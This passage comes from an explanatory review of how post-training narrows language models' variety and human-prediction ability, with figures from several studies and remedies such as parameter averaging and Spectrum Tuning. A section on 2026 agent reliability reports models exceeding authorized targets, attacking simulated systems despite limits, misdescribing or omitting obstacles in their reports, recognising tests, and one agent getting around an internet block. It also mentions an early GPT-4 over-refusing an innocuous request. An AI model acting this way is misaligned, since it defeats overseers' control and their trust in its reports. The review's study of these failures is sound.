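| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

Springer and colleagues say that the reduction is larger in larger models here too. But in these figures, the variety after SFT is roughly flat across sizes, and the gap widens between the first two sizes and then narrows. The largest of these models is only about four times the size of the smallest, compared with 144 times in the Qwen series, so noise could easily hide a gradual trend.

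This series nevertheless has an advantage over Qwen and Llama, because all its models received the same training examples, while developers may use different data or methods for different sizes of a released assistant. There is good evidence that the gap widens with size in Qwen and Llama, but weaker evidence that size alone widens it.

### Trends by ability

The table below collects the results. In the rows for Luo, Yang and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues, and Thede and colleagues, the gap is how much a finished assistant loses after further training. In the other rows, it is the difference from a base model. A dash means the result does not establish a trend.

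| Study | Measure | Parameters | Trend in score as size grows | Trend in gap as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Programming with an assistant prompt | 13 million to 52 billion | Rises | Turns from a loss into a gain |
| Askell and colleagues | Lambada with an assistant prompt | 13 million to 52 billion | Rises | Small loss, no significant trend |
| Bai and colleagues | Seven tests, zero-shot | Up to 52 billion | Rises | Turns from a loss into a gain |
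| Bai and colleagues | Seven tests, few-shot | Up to 52 billion | Rises | Loss disappears |
| Li and colleagues | Ranking of the right word on Lambada | 7 and 70 billion | Improves | Unchanged |
| Harmon and colleagues | Forgetting after assistant training | Several sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | — | Narrows |
| Luo, Yang and colleagues | Older abilities of BLOOMZ | 1.1 to 7.1 billion | Mostly rises | Mostly widens |
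| Shenfeld and colleagues | Old skills after chemistry training | 3 to 14 billion | Starts higher | Unchanged trade-off |
| Thede and colleagues | Forgetting in CapTrack | Several sizes | — | No consistent trend |
| Hu and colleagues | Group opinions in SimBench | Several sizes | Rises with the logarithm of size | — |
| Zhang, Diddee and colleagues | Distinct answers | 1 to 405 billion | Mostly falls | — |
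| Springer and colleagues | Variety of stories, released models | 0.5 to 72 billion | Falls, with one exception in Llama | Widens |
| Springer and colleagues | Variety of stories, their own models | 0.6 to 2.5 billion | Roughly flat | No steady trend |

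## What the cost looks like in the strongest models

In the studies of model size, the largest model compared with its base version has 72 billion parameters. Such comparisons are hard to extend to the strongest models of 2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their leading models to the public only as assistants. Outsiders can measure how varied an assistant's responses are or how easily it can be steered, but they can't compare the results with those of its base model. If the assistant's stories are all alike, the cause could be post-training, the pretraining data or the prompt.

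Developers have both the base model and the assistant trained from it, and could publish a comparison of the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model of September 2026, has chapters on safe answers, resistance to attacks, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring, but none of the headings in these chapters mentions the base model. Open models can't fully replace such a comparison. Binz and colleagues note that the latest generations of Qwen have no public base models in the larger sizes. The best predictor of human responses in their study was an older model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters.

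### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a rare exception. OpenAI gave multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and academic exams to GPT-4's base model and the RLHF version. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining and that RLHF did not significantly affect it. The averages could be this close even if RLHF caused the kind of forgetting that Harmon and colleagues counted.

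RLHF helped much more on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs correct answers with false but appealing ones. The base model scored only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and RLHF then raised the score greatly. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. A model trained to predict text is likely to predict the proverb, which gives the wrong answer, so it does better on this test by moving away from the most familiar text.

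Post-training significantly worsened calibration on a subset of MMLU, where the base model's confidence in each answer option had generally matched how often that option was correct. The base model could not have achieved this match by spreading its confidence evenly across the options, since it answered 86.4% of the full test correctly when given five examples.

Users could recover some of the lost calibration by asking the model how confident it was. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after the researchers rescaled those probabilities to correct for general overconfidence. The practical loss for someone deciding which answers to check was therefore smaller than the token probabilities suggest.

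When OpenAI used RLHF to train its models to refuse harmful requests, it could also make them refuse innocuous ones or hedge too much. An early version of GPT-4 declined to help a user who asked where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI partly fixed this by having another copy of GPT-4 classify the model's answers according to written rules, and rewarding the model both for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing permitted ones. A later version disapproved of smoking but listed places to buy cheaper cigarettes. The problem came from a reward that did not distinguish well enough between requests, so a better reward could reduce it.

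The comparison is more than three years old, and post-training has grown since then. It also covers only knowledge, truthfulness and calibration. OpenAI did not compare how varied the two versions' stories were or how well they took on other perspectives, the areas where smaller models lost the most.

### Unfamiliar tasks

If post-training seriously damaged the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the best assistants should do badly on tests of that ability. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model sees.

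OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead gives 99.9%, a score from a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing developers. Both scores come from the same model, so the 37-point difference is due to the software around it. As in comparisons with base models, the score depends partly on how well the test's format suits the model.

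Even the lower score shows that a heavily post-trained assistant can be very good at unfamiliar tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI can test the base model, so the score can't rule out that post-training made the model less flexible in some ways. But a base model that only continued the text it was given would probably not play the game at all. Post-training is therefore more likely to have helped this kind of flexibility than harmed it, just as it helped InstructGPT follow instructions outside its training data.

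OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November 2026, mostly concern professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments. These figures come from OpenAI, and they compare one assistant with an earlier one, not an assistant with its base model.

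In a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. If every question were equally hard, a model would need 91% accuracy on each attempt to reach that figure. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the model's accuracy on a single attempt must lie between 62.5% and 91%. It got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once, and an analyst who runs it only once can't tell which questions those are.

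### Similar answers from different companies

The clearest sign that commercial models have lost flexibility is how alike their answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They chose 100 for their main experiment, and people checked that each allowed many good answers. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0.

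The researchers turned each answer into an embedding and measured the similarity between pairs, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. The average was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

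In another example, two models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth, but both were Qwen models and probably shared much of their training. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest that models from different companies may also share training data, including text written by other models. Asking a second company's assistant may therefore add less variety than a user expects.

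Jiang and colleagues also tested how reward models score such answers. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers, and the researchers compared the average ratings with the scores from six reward models. The scores matched the ratings less closely among answers that people had rated as similarly good. They conclude that reward models often give different scores to equally good answers. Under RLHF, such differences would narrow a model's range of answers even if users had no preference among them. But a correlation tends to fall when the items compared hardly differ, so part of this drop would appear even if a reward model were equally accurate on all answers.

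#### How similar two different ideas look

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on how similar two different answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. In one version of their paper, they say that these pairs only illustrate the scale and aren't a matched baseline.

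Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a better baseline in Jiang and colleagues' own data. They took pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by having a language model label each answer's main idea and by grouping the answers' embeddings.

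| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |

Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language and at a similar length, but some remains unexplained. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs of different ideas. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models and requests, and because Jiang and colleagues' text refers to individual pairs while their chart's caption describes averages for each request.

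Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, asking for metaphors about 12 topics. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original result. For time, 80.5% of all answers included a river, as did 85.1% of those that offered only one metaphor. Fortier and colleagues had found a similar share in a Llama base model that they prompted like an assistant. Each model's answers varied least on time, so the other topics would give a less extreme picture.

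Human writers might also choose the river most of the time, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Neither study measured how varied people's answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from online workers but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

#### What a base model adds to the comparison

Both studies also lack base models, so they can't show how much of the similarity post-training added. Karouzos and colleagues help fill this gap with measurements of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The average distance in meaning between its answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think version and 0.11 in Instruct, which means similarity rose from 0.68 to 0.88 and 0.89.

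So the base model's answers were already far more alike than unrelated texts, as we would expect from Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, and post-training raised their similarity by about 0.2. These numbers can't be compared directly with the 0.8 threshold, because Karouzos and colleagues used a different embedding model, a lower temperature and some tasks with only one correct answer. Still, the increase suggests that assistants' answers are alike partly because post-training reduced their variety, at least in a small open model.

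Answers with similar embeddings can still contradict each other. On PRISM, a collection of prompts on contested topics, the Think version's answers had 78% less variety in meaning than its base model's. Yet when Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to compare pairs of its answers, they found more contradiction than agreement. The model may have been expressing different positions in similar language or simply being inconsistent, and the test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. In the Instruct version, agreement outweighed contradiction, so its positions seem to have converged along with its wording.

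#### Whether users can get more variety

The newer commercial models can give less typical answers when a prompt calls for them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. This is some evidence that the models can produce a wider range of answers than they give by default, which is consistent with default collapse.

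The increase in distinct ideas was less convincing. With the poet prompt, the effective number of ideas (a count that gives less weight to rare ones) rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but that difference could be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the strongest rewordings. Some of those answers may have contained new images, and others may have been too obscure to make a clear comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether people liked the results.

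### A widening gap across Qwen generations

Researchers can also use open models to check whether the loss of flexibility is growing as post-training develops. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201, their collection of behavioural experiments, to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions across four generations of Qwen. The base models became better at predicting people with each generation, but the gap between them and the instruction-tuned versions widened.

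The table gives the gap as Cohen's d. It also gives the chance that a randomly chosen score from the assistant is worse than one from the base model, again assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Generation | Gap | Chance that the assistant's score is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 | 51.1% |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 | 53.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 | 54.5% |

The gap is eight times as large in the last generation as in the first, but it is still small. A wider gap doesn't mean newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did, because the base models they are compared with have improved.

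Most of the increase happened in one step, between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. This fits a change in one developer's methods at least as well as a steady industry-wide trend. The missing large base models may also affect the comparison, since the averages for recent generations rely on smaller models. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that the effect gets worse with each new generation. That is accurate for Qwen, but Binz and colleagues did not measure such a trend in the other two families.

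The size of the gap depends about as much on the type of experiment as on the model generation. According to The Decoder, the average gap ranged from 0.06 in economic games to 0.18 in experiments on language. A company simulating buyers and sellers therefore has less reason to avoid an assistant model than a psychologist has when studying how people read.

Further training doesn't have to widen the gap. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller collection of the same kind of experiments. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than it had before fine-tuning, with an average effect of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. The result suggests that assistants get worse at predicting people because of what their post-training rewards.

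If leading commercial models follow the same pattern as Qwen, their gaps may have grown too. Their post-training is probably more extensive than Qwen's, but it differs in ways that outsiders can't see, so the open models are only a rough guide to them.

### What developers are trying to build

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it wanted its models to have reasonable default behaviour that reflects the values of a wide range of users. It also wanted users to be able to customize that behaviour within broad limits, and the public to have a say in what those limits are. Under this goal, a model's ability to change its behaviour on request matters more than how varied its default answers are.

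By this standard, a good test of an assistant would measure how much its answers change when a user asks for something different. The alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra system card instead has headings on obeying restrictions, not deceiving users and avoiding misaligned behaviour in realistic work. OpenAI may test customization elsewhere, but its safety tests focus on what the model should never do.

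OpenAI seems to regard a recognizable house style as a defect. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's claim that documents written by GPT-6.2 Astra "read less like AI". IBTimes UK adds that OpenAI trained the model to follow professionals' templates and promises less filler and fewer generic takeaways. Business customers would welcome these changes, but a template only governs a document's form, and a model can put the same few ideas into many templates.

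### Whether the strongest models are reliable

A loss of variety might be acceptable if it made behaviour dependable. The leading models of 2026 work as agents, which use software tools to complete long tasks with little supervision. For an agent, reliability includes staying within the limits the user sets, even when breaking them would help finish the task.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra gave very different results. OpenAI built the first after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-6 Astra never did, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when tested without the safeguards used in its public version.

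The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the reverse order in simulated hacking exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorized attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra continued after being told that anything not on a list of targets was out of bounds. Its reasoning sometimes identified an action as outside the limits, but it went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

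These results don't strictly contradict each other. AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model could complete more attacks without attempting more. AISI also tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have detected it was in a simulation. But the two tests together show that a score of 0% on one set of tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

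#### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user, and in some tests it also inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

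The trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra was between persistence and restraint. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is done, but worse at staying within users' limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used external tools when it was unsafe to do so.

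Persistence helps an agent handle unfamiliar tasks. If it can't open a file in the usual way, it has to find another way. The same tendency becomes dangerous when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. In this case, greater flexibility seems to have come with lower reliability, although OpenAI had not yet established what caused the decline. Press accounts describe a model that pursued its task too far, which is different from persona drift.

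This trade-off has little to do with how varied a model's answers are. A model could tell the same story every time and still exceed its authority, and nothing in the accounts suggests that OpenAI could have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra by making its answers more uniform. So narrowing assistants' answers did not produce this kind of reliability.

#### The next release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. According to its system card, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar problem, so it appears to have released the new model with part of that problem unsolved. OpenAI also changed which high-risk requests the model refuses, after finding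 that users could more easily trick it into answering them.

Some of the added reliability came from outside the model. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems after an agent got around a block on internet access. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. Such a restriction works even if the model's character is unreliable, and it doesn't narrow the model's answers. But it limits what an agent can do, and it isn't an option for customers who want the agent to use the internet.

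The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. This makes reliability harder to measure, because a model that recognizes tests may behave well only during tests. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) summarizes, in Ukrainian, an article OpenAI published on this problem in December 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that passing fixed tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and it now also monitors real use and has AI agents search for failures.

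A test can also make a model look less reliable than it is in use. In a recent OpenAI study, models that more often reasoned about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases.

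## Whether one model can keep both

Developers trained most of the assistants discussed so far to give helpful answers and did little to protect variety or prediction, so the losses could be a side effect of current methods. Li and colleagues argue that some loss would remain under any method, because acting well and predicting well require different probabilities.

### The argument for a fundamental conflict

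Li and colleagues use "agent" to mean a model that works toward a goal over many steps. Such a model has to be able to predict roughly what it will do later. If it starts a proof by contradiction, for example, it needs to reach the contradiction some hundreds of tokens later. A model that predicts other people's proofs has to assign some probability to the author making a mistake, changing method or giving up. The predictor therefore has to keep as much uncertainty as real text contains, including the long-term uncertainty that an agent has to keep low.

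Li and colleagues support this with the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, which defines the value of a situation s as the most an agent can expect to earn from it:

V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The sum runs over every situation that could follow. If these probabilities are the same for all actions, the agent's choice doesn't affect what comes next, so planning is useless. If the agent can pick the next situation, it does at least as well as when chance decides. For example, if a story earns 1 with a good ending and 0 with a bad one, a writer who chooses the ending can earn 1, while tossing a coin for it earns 0.5 on average.

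A language model's later text is partly random because it is sampled, so the model has to plan around that randomness. Reward training can reduce the randomness by concentrating probability on phrases that earned high rewards before. Li and colleagues use this to explain why assistants repeat long phrases from one answer to the next. They expect the same from any model adapted from a next-token predictor, even under very different training methods.

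They also explain why a base model can't simply act as an agent when asked. A prompt leaves most choices open, so the base model has to spread its probability over many possible documents. It also relies heavily on the most recent words, which usually predict the next word in human text better than distant ones. A single bad token can therefore throw it off course. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being an error, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and each error makes others more likely.

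### What one distribution cannot do

Within a single context, one set of probabilities cannot match two different distributions. In the fruit example, people use the four words equally often, so a predictor does best by giving each 25%, with an average loss of 2 bits. Suppose users of an assistant prefer "apple" 97% of the time. An even mixture of the two distributions gives "apple" 61% and the other words 13% each. This raises the loss on human text to 2.39 bits and still produces "apple" far less often than users want.

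Variety and average reward conflict in the same way, but the unavoidable loss of reward can be very small. If ten jokes have ratings spread evenly from 7.9 to 8.0, a model that tells all of them equally often averages 7.95, only 0.05 less than one that always tells the best joke. When many answers are almost equally good, this conflict can't justify giving only one of them.

But a language model has a different distribution for every context. It can give "apple" a probability of 97% after a user's question and 25% in the middle of a novel without contradiction. The objection that prompts leave too much open applies to a base model, which has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. A developer can train a model with an explicit signal of the kind of text, and chat formatting already provides one.

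Li and colleagues reasonably limit their claim to models of fixed capacity, in which two behaviours compete for the same parameters, but they don't specify how large the loss must be. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original parameters unchanged during training and stores all changes in small additional matrices. If a developer trains an assistant this way, removing the matrices restores the base model exactly. A program could add them for chats and remove them for prediction, so keeping both behaviours requires no more extra capacity than the matrices provide.

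A shortage of capacity also fits the evidence on model size poorly. If it were the main cause, larger models should lose less. But Llama 2 lost as much ability to rank the right word at 70 billion parameters as at 7 billion, and larger Qwen and Llama models lost more variety in their stories than smaller ones.

Training one network to keep assistant behaviour separate from human text prediction is harder than adding a switch between them. Assistants predicted human text worse than their base models even when the text had no chat formatting, so chat training had affected other contexts. The same parameters produce both behaviours, and ordinary assistant training does nothing to preserve the model's ability to predict human text. Some requests also need both behaviours at once. If a user asks in a chat how an angry customer would reply, the model has to predict the customer's words to give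 a helpful answer.

Another gap in the planning argument is that it gives a reason for each answer to follow a plan, but not for every answer to follow the same one. A novelist can choose a plot at random and then stick to it. With 16 equally likely plots, the stories have at least 4 bits of variety, however predictable each becomes once its plot is fixed. Choosing a plot at random wouldn't help a model predict somebody else's novel, because the model has no access to that author's plan and has to assign probability to several plots until the text reveals the right one.

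### Averaging parameters before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find a good compromise between reliability and flexibility in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model, first on example conversations and then with RLHF. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

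They then averaged the model's parameters from before and after RLHF:

averaged parameters = (1 − α) × before + α × after

If a parameter was 0.2 before RLHF and 0.6 after it, an α of 0.5 gives 0.4. Raising α keeps more of the reward but less of the old skills. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, LoRA and penalizing changes to the parameters. On two of three benchmarks, it also did better than replaying pretraining text, the remedy that had worked for InstructGPT, even when there was four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. The replayed text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

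Every method, including averaging, lowered the reward. But the trade-off varied between layers, and averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the old skills. Lin and colleagues suggest that different tasks share basic features in those layers, such as word representations. They therefore divided the network into parts and chose a separate α for each, which improved the trade-off further. They repeated the test on Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model.

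The experiments measured skills with correct answers, so they provide little evidence about variety or prediction. The "before" model had also already been through SFT, so averaging could not recover what SFT had removed. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) applies a related idea to variety by copying selected layers of the base model back into the finished assistant. On open-ended questions, copying the selected layers produced more varied answers than copying the same number of the earliest or latest layers, and precision stayed high.

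### Choosing a plan before answering

Springer and colleagues developed a method that works much like the novelist who picks a plot at random. They treat an answer as the result of two choices, what to write about and how to write it. Post-training should improve the second, but ordinary SFT also copies the narrow range of subjects in its examples. Their method, annotation-anchored training, separates the two choices in three steps:

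1. Before pretraining, another language model labels each passage with short tags for features such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to write the tags and then the passage.
2. During SFT, each example contains a prompt, tags and an answer. The answer counts toward the training loss, but the tags almost never do, so training doesn't directly push the model toward the tags in the examples.
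3. In use, the model writes tags at random, as it learned to do in pretraining, and then an answer that fits them. The program removes the tags before showing the answer.

When asked for a story, a model with ordinary SFT wrote about a girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean. An anchored model first produced tags for Baghdad and a man called Mir Hussein, then wrote a story about him and a young woman. The table gives the average entropy of the stories. The last column shows the share of the gap between the ordinary base model and ordinary SFT that the method closed.

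| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Springer and colleagues highlight the largest model, which lost about one-sixth as much variety with anchoring as with ordinary SFT (0.26 compared with 1.68). The other two models lost between a quarter and half as much. The anchored models also gave more varied answers on three collections of chat prompts.

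Anchoring hardly changed accuracy. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, the largest anchored model averaged 62.3% and the ordinary one 62.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 36.4% and 35.4%. The anchored model's stories were more varied at a given level of quality, as judged by a language model, although the examples contain some odd prose, such as a story in which the crime rate soars and then there is an "alarming decline in the medical field".

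Two further experiments show that the method needs both the tags and the special pretraining. When the anchored models answered without writing tags first, the variety of their answers fell to roughly the level of ordinary SFT (7.01 for the largest). Adding tags only during SFT, to models with ordinary pretraining, helped little. A developer therefore can't apply the method to an existing model and would have to label the pretraining data and pretrain a new one.

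The method also protects only partly against narrow examples. When Springer and colleagues varied the range of topics in the SFT data, the range in the anchored models' stories still changed somewhat, though much less than with ordinary SFT. They didn't test RLHF after SFT. A reward for the whole answer would favour tags that lead to high-scoring answers, so it could narrow the plans again unless developers also excluded the tags from that training. The method is designed for choices that a prompt leaves open, and the experiments don't show whether it helps a model predict people or take a perspective on request.

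### Training on many valid answers

Spectrum Tuning changes the training data instead. Sorensen and colleagues train a base model on tasks with many valid answers, such as one person's survey responses, poems in a given format or draws from a numerical distribution. Each training sequence contains a description of the task followed by examples in random order, and only the examples' outputs count toward the loss.

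The model has only the description to go on when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over every output that fits the description. For later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier ones. In a fifth of the sequences, the researchers leave out the description, so the model has to rely on the examples alone. They train the model on about 38,800 sequences, once each, because repetition could teach it the particular samples instead of the distribution they came from.

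They tested the method on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using data sources left out of training. When the prompt contained only a description, 100 attempts produced on average 40.5 distinct valid answers for Gemma, 32.2 for Qwen and 37.4 for Llama. The ordinary versions produced at most 6.2, 10.1 and 24.0. More than 60% of the tuned models' answers were valid, compared with less than 20% for the base models, and about half of the valid answers were distinct.

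The tuned models also kept the base models' ability to learn from a person's earlier answers. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's average loss was 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning, slightly better than the base model's 1.50. In 21 comparisons of how well models matched a target distribution, the tuned models did better than their base models in ten, about equally well in ten and worse in one.

The tuned models lose abilities that the assistants have. On general tests, they score about the same as the base models and mostly lower than the assistants. People also judged Gemma's answers to two sets of chat prompts. On one set, the tuned model gave more distinct usable answers than either the base model or the assistant. On the other, it did no better than the base model and often ignored requirements such as "In five words". Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that giving the best single chat answer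 and covering the range of possible answers well may conflict so much that each needs its own model.

They also applied the training to finished assistants. The average number of distinct valid answers rose from 11.7 to 33.4, close to the 36.7 achieved when starting from base models. The quick recovery suggests that assistant training had mostly suppressed this ability rather than erased it. These results don't show how much of their chat skill the models kept.

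*Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that training a model for variety is not enough when the proportions of its outputs matter. It describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models on prompts that named a distribution. The models then sampled more accurately, even from families of distributions that were not in the training data.

#### Centaur

Centaur, which was trained on experiment transcripts, shows that further training can make a model better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues measured an average improvement of 0.28 on new tasks, which is about two and a half times the average loss from instruction tuning (0.11).

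This doesn't make Centaur a model that keeps both. It learned to respond as a participant would, including the mistakes. An assistant that did this would repeat common errors when a user asked a reasoning question. Centaur might still follow instructions outside experiment transcripts, but the evaluation measured how well it predicts human responses, which can't show whether it is a usable assistant. Binz and colleagues list methods that combine accurate prediction with the practical benefits of an assistant as future work.

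### Setting the share of each perspective

Spectrum Tuning leaves out reward training, which developers use to make answers helpful. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* keeps the reward and adds a target for how often each perspective should appear. On a question about individualism, for example, a developer could ask for half the answers to favour each side. Training then maximizes the usual RLHF objective while keeping the model's mix of perspectives close to the target.

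Dierking and colleagues prove what the best solution looks like if every answer expresses exactly one perspective:

new probability of an answer = its RLHF probability × (new share of its perspective ÷ RLHF share of its perspective)

Suppose RLHF would produce two answers for side A, with probabilities of 57% and 38%, and one answer for side B, with a probability of 5%. If the model must instead split exactly evenly between the sides, the answers for A fall to 30% and 20%, and the answer for B rises to 50%. The two answers for A keep their ratio of 3 to 2 because only the frequencies of the sides change.

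This correction preserves what the model learned from the reward about good answers within each perspective. It also preserves any lack of variety within each perspective. If RLHF had left the model with one standard argument for each side, the corrected model would switch between those two arguments.

Developers can also apply the target as a penalty and accept a partial match. The resulting shares are a weighted geometric average of the RLHF shares and the target. In the example above, equal weights would give about 81% for A and 19% for B. The penalty also prevents the extreme collapse that strong reward training causes. Suppose the best answer for A scores 0.1 higher than the best answer for B. As β grows, ordinary RLHF drives B's share toward zero, but with an even target and a penalty weight of 1, the split approaches 52.5 to 47.5. A larger reward gap or a weaker penalty could still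 leave B with very little.

The researchers can't measure these shares exactly, so they use an approximation called stance-distribution matching. One language model decides whether a question is relevant to the chosen disagreement, and another places each answer on a scale from 1 to 7. An answer gets more reward if its position has recently been rarer than the target, and less if it has been too common.

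The program pools the ratings across questions, because estimating the shares for each question would take many answers. A model could take the same side every time on one question, as long as other questions balanced it out. Dierking and colleagues argue that the pooled version is the more natural aim for a deployed assistant, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

They report two preliminary runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target for another.

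| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded value | Competitiveness | Indulgence |
| Default probability of the rewarded side, first checkpoint to last | 43% → 97% | 82% → 91% |
| Value with a target | Acceptance of hierarchy | Individualism |
| KL divergence from the target, before and after training | 0.58 → 0.24 | 1.12 → 0.67 |

In both runs, the model learned the rewarded side while moving closer to the target on the other value. The second run was harder because many of its questions involved both values and the reward pulled some answers away from the target. The target included no neutral answers, and much of the second run's improvement came from a drop in these from 24% to 14%.

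These results are encouraging, but they come from comparing the final model only with the one before training, not with one trained on the reward alone. The same judge supplied the training signal and rated the final answers, so the model may have partly learned that judge's habits. Dierking and colleagues also don't claim that the method preserves steerability. Someone who wants both a balanced default and a model that can take either side when asked may need to add training such as their recognition repair. The method also leaves the developer to decide what the right proportions are.

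### Asking for several answers at once

Researchers have tested these training methods for preserving variety or perspectives only on small models. The largest had 2.5 billion parameters for annotation-anchored training, 7 billion for model averaging, 8 billion for stance-distribution matching and 14 billion for Spectrum Tuning. Larger released models lost more variety, so success at these sizes may not carry over to the largest models.

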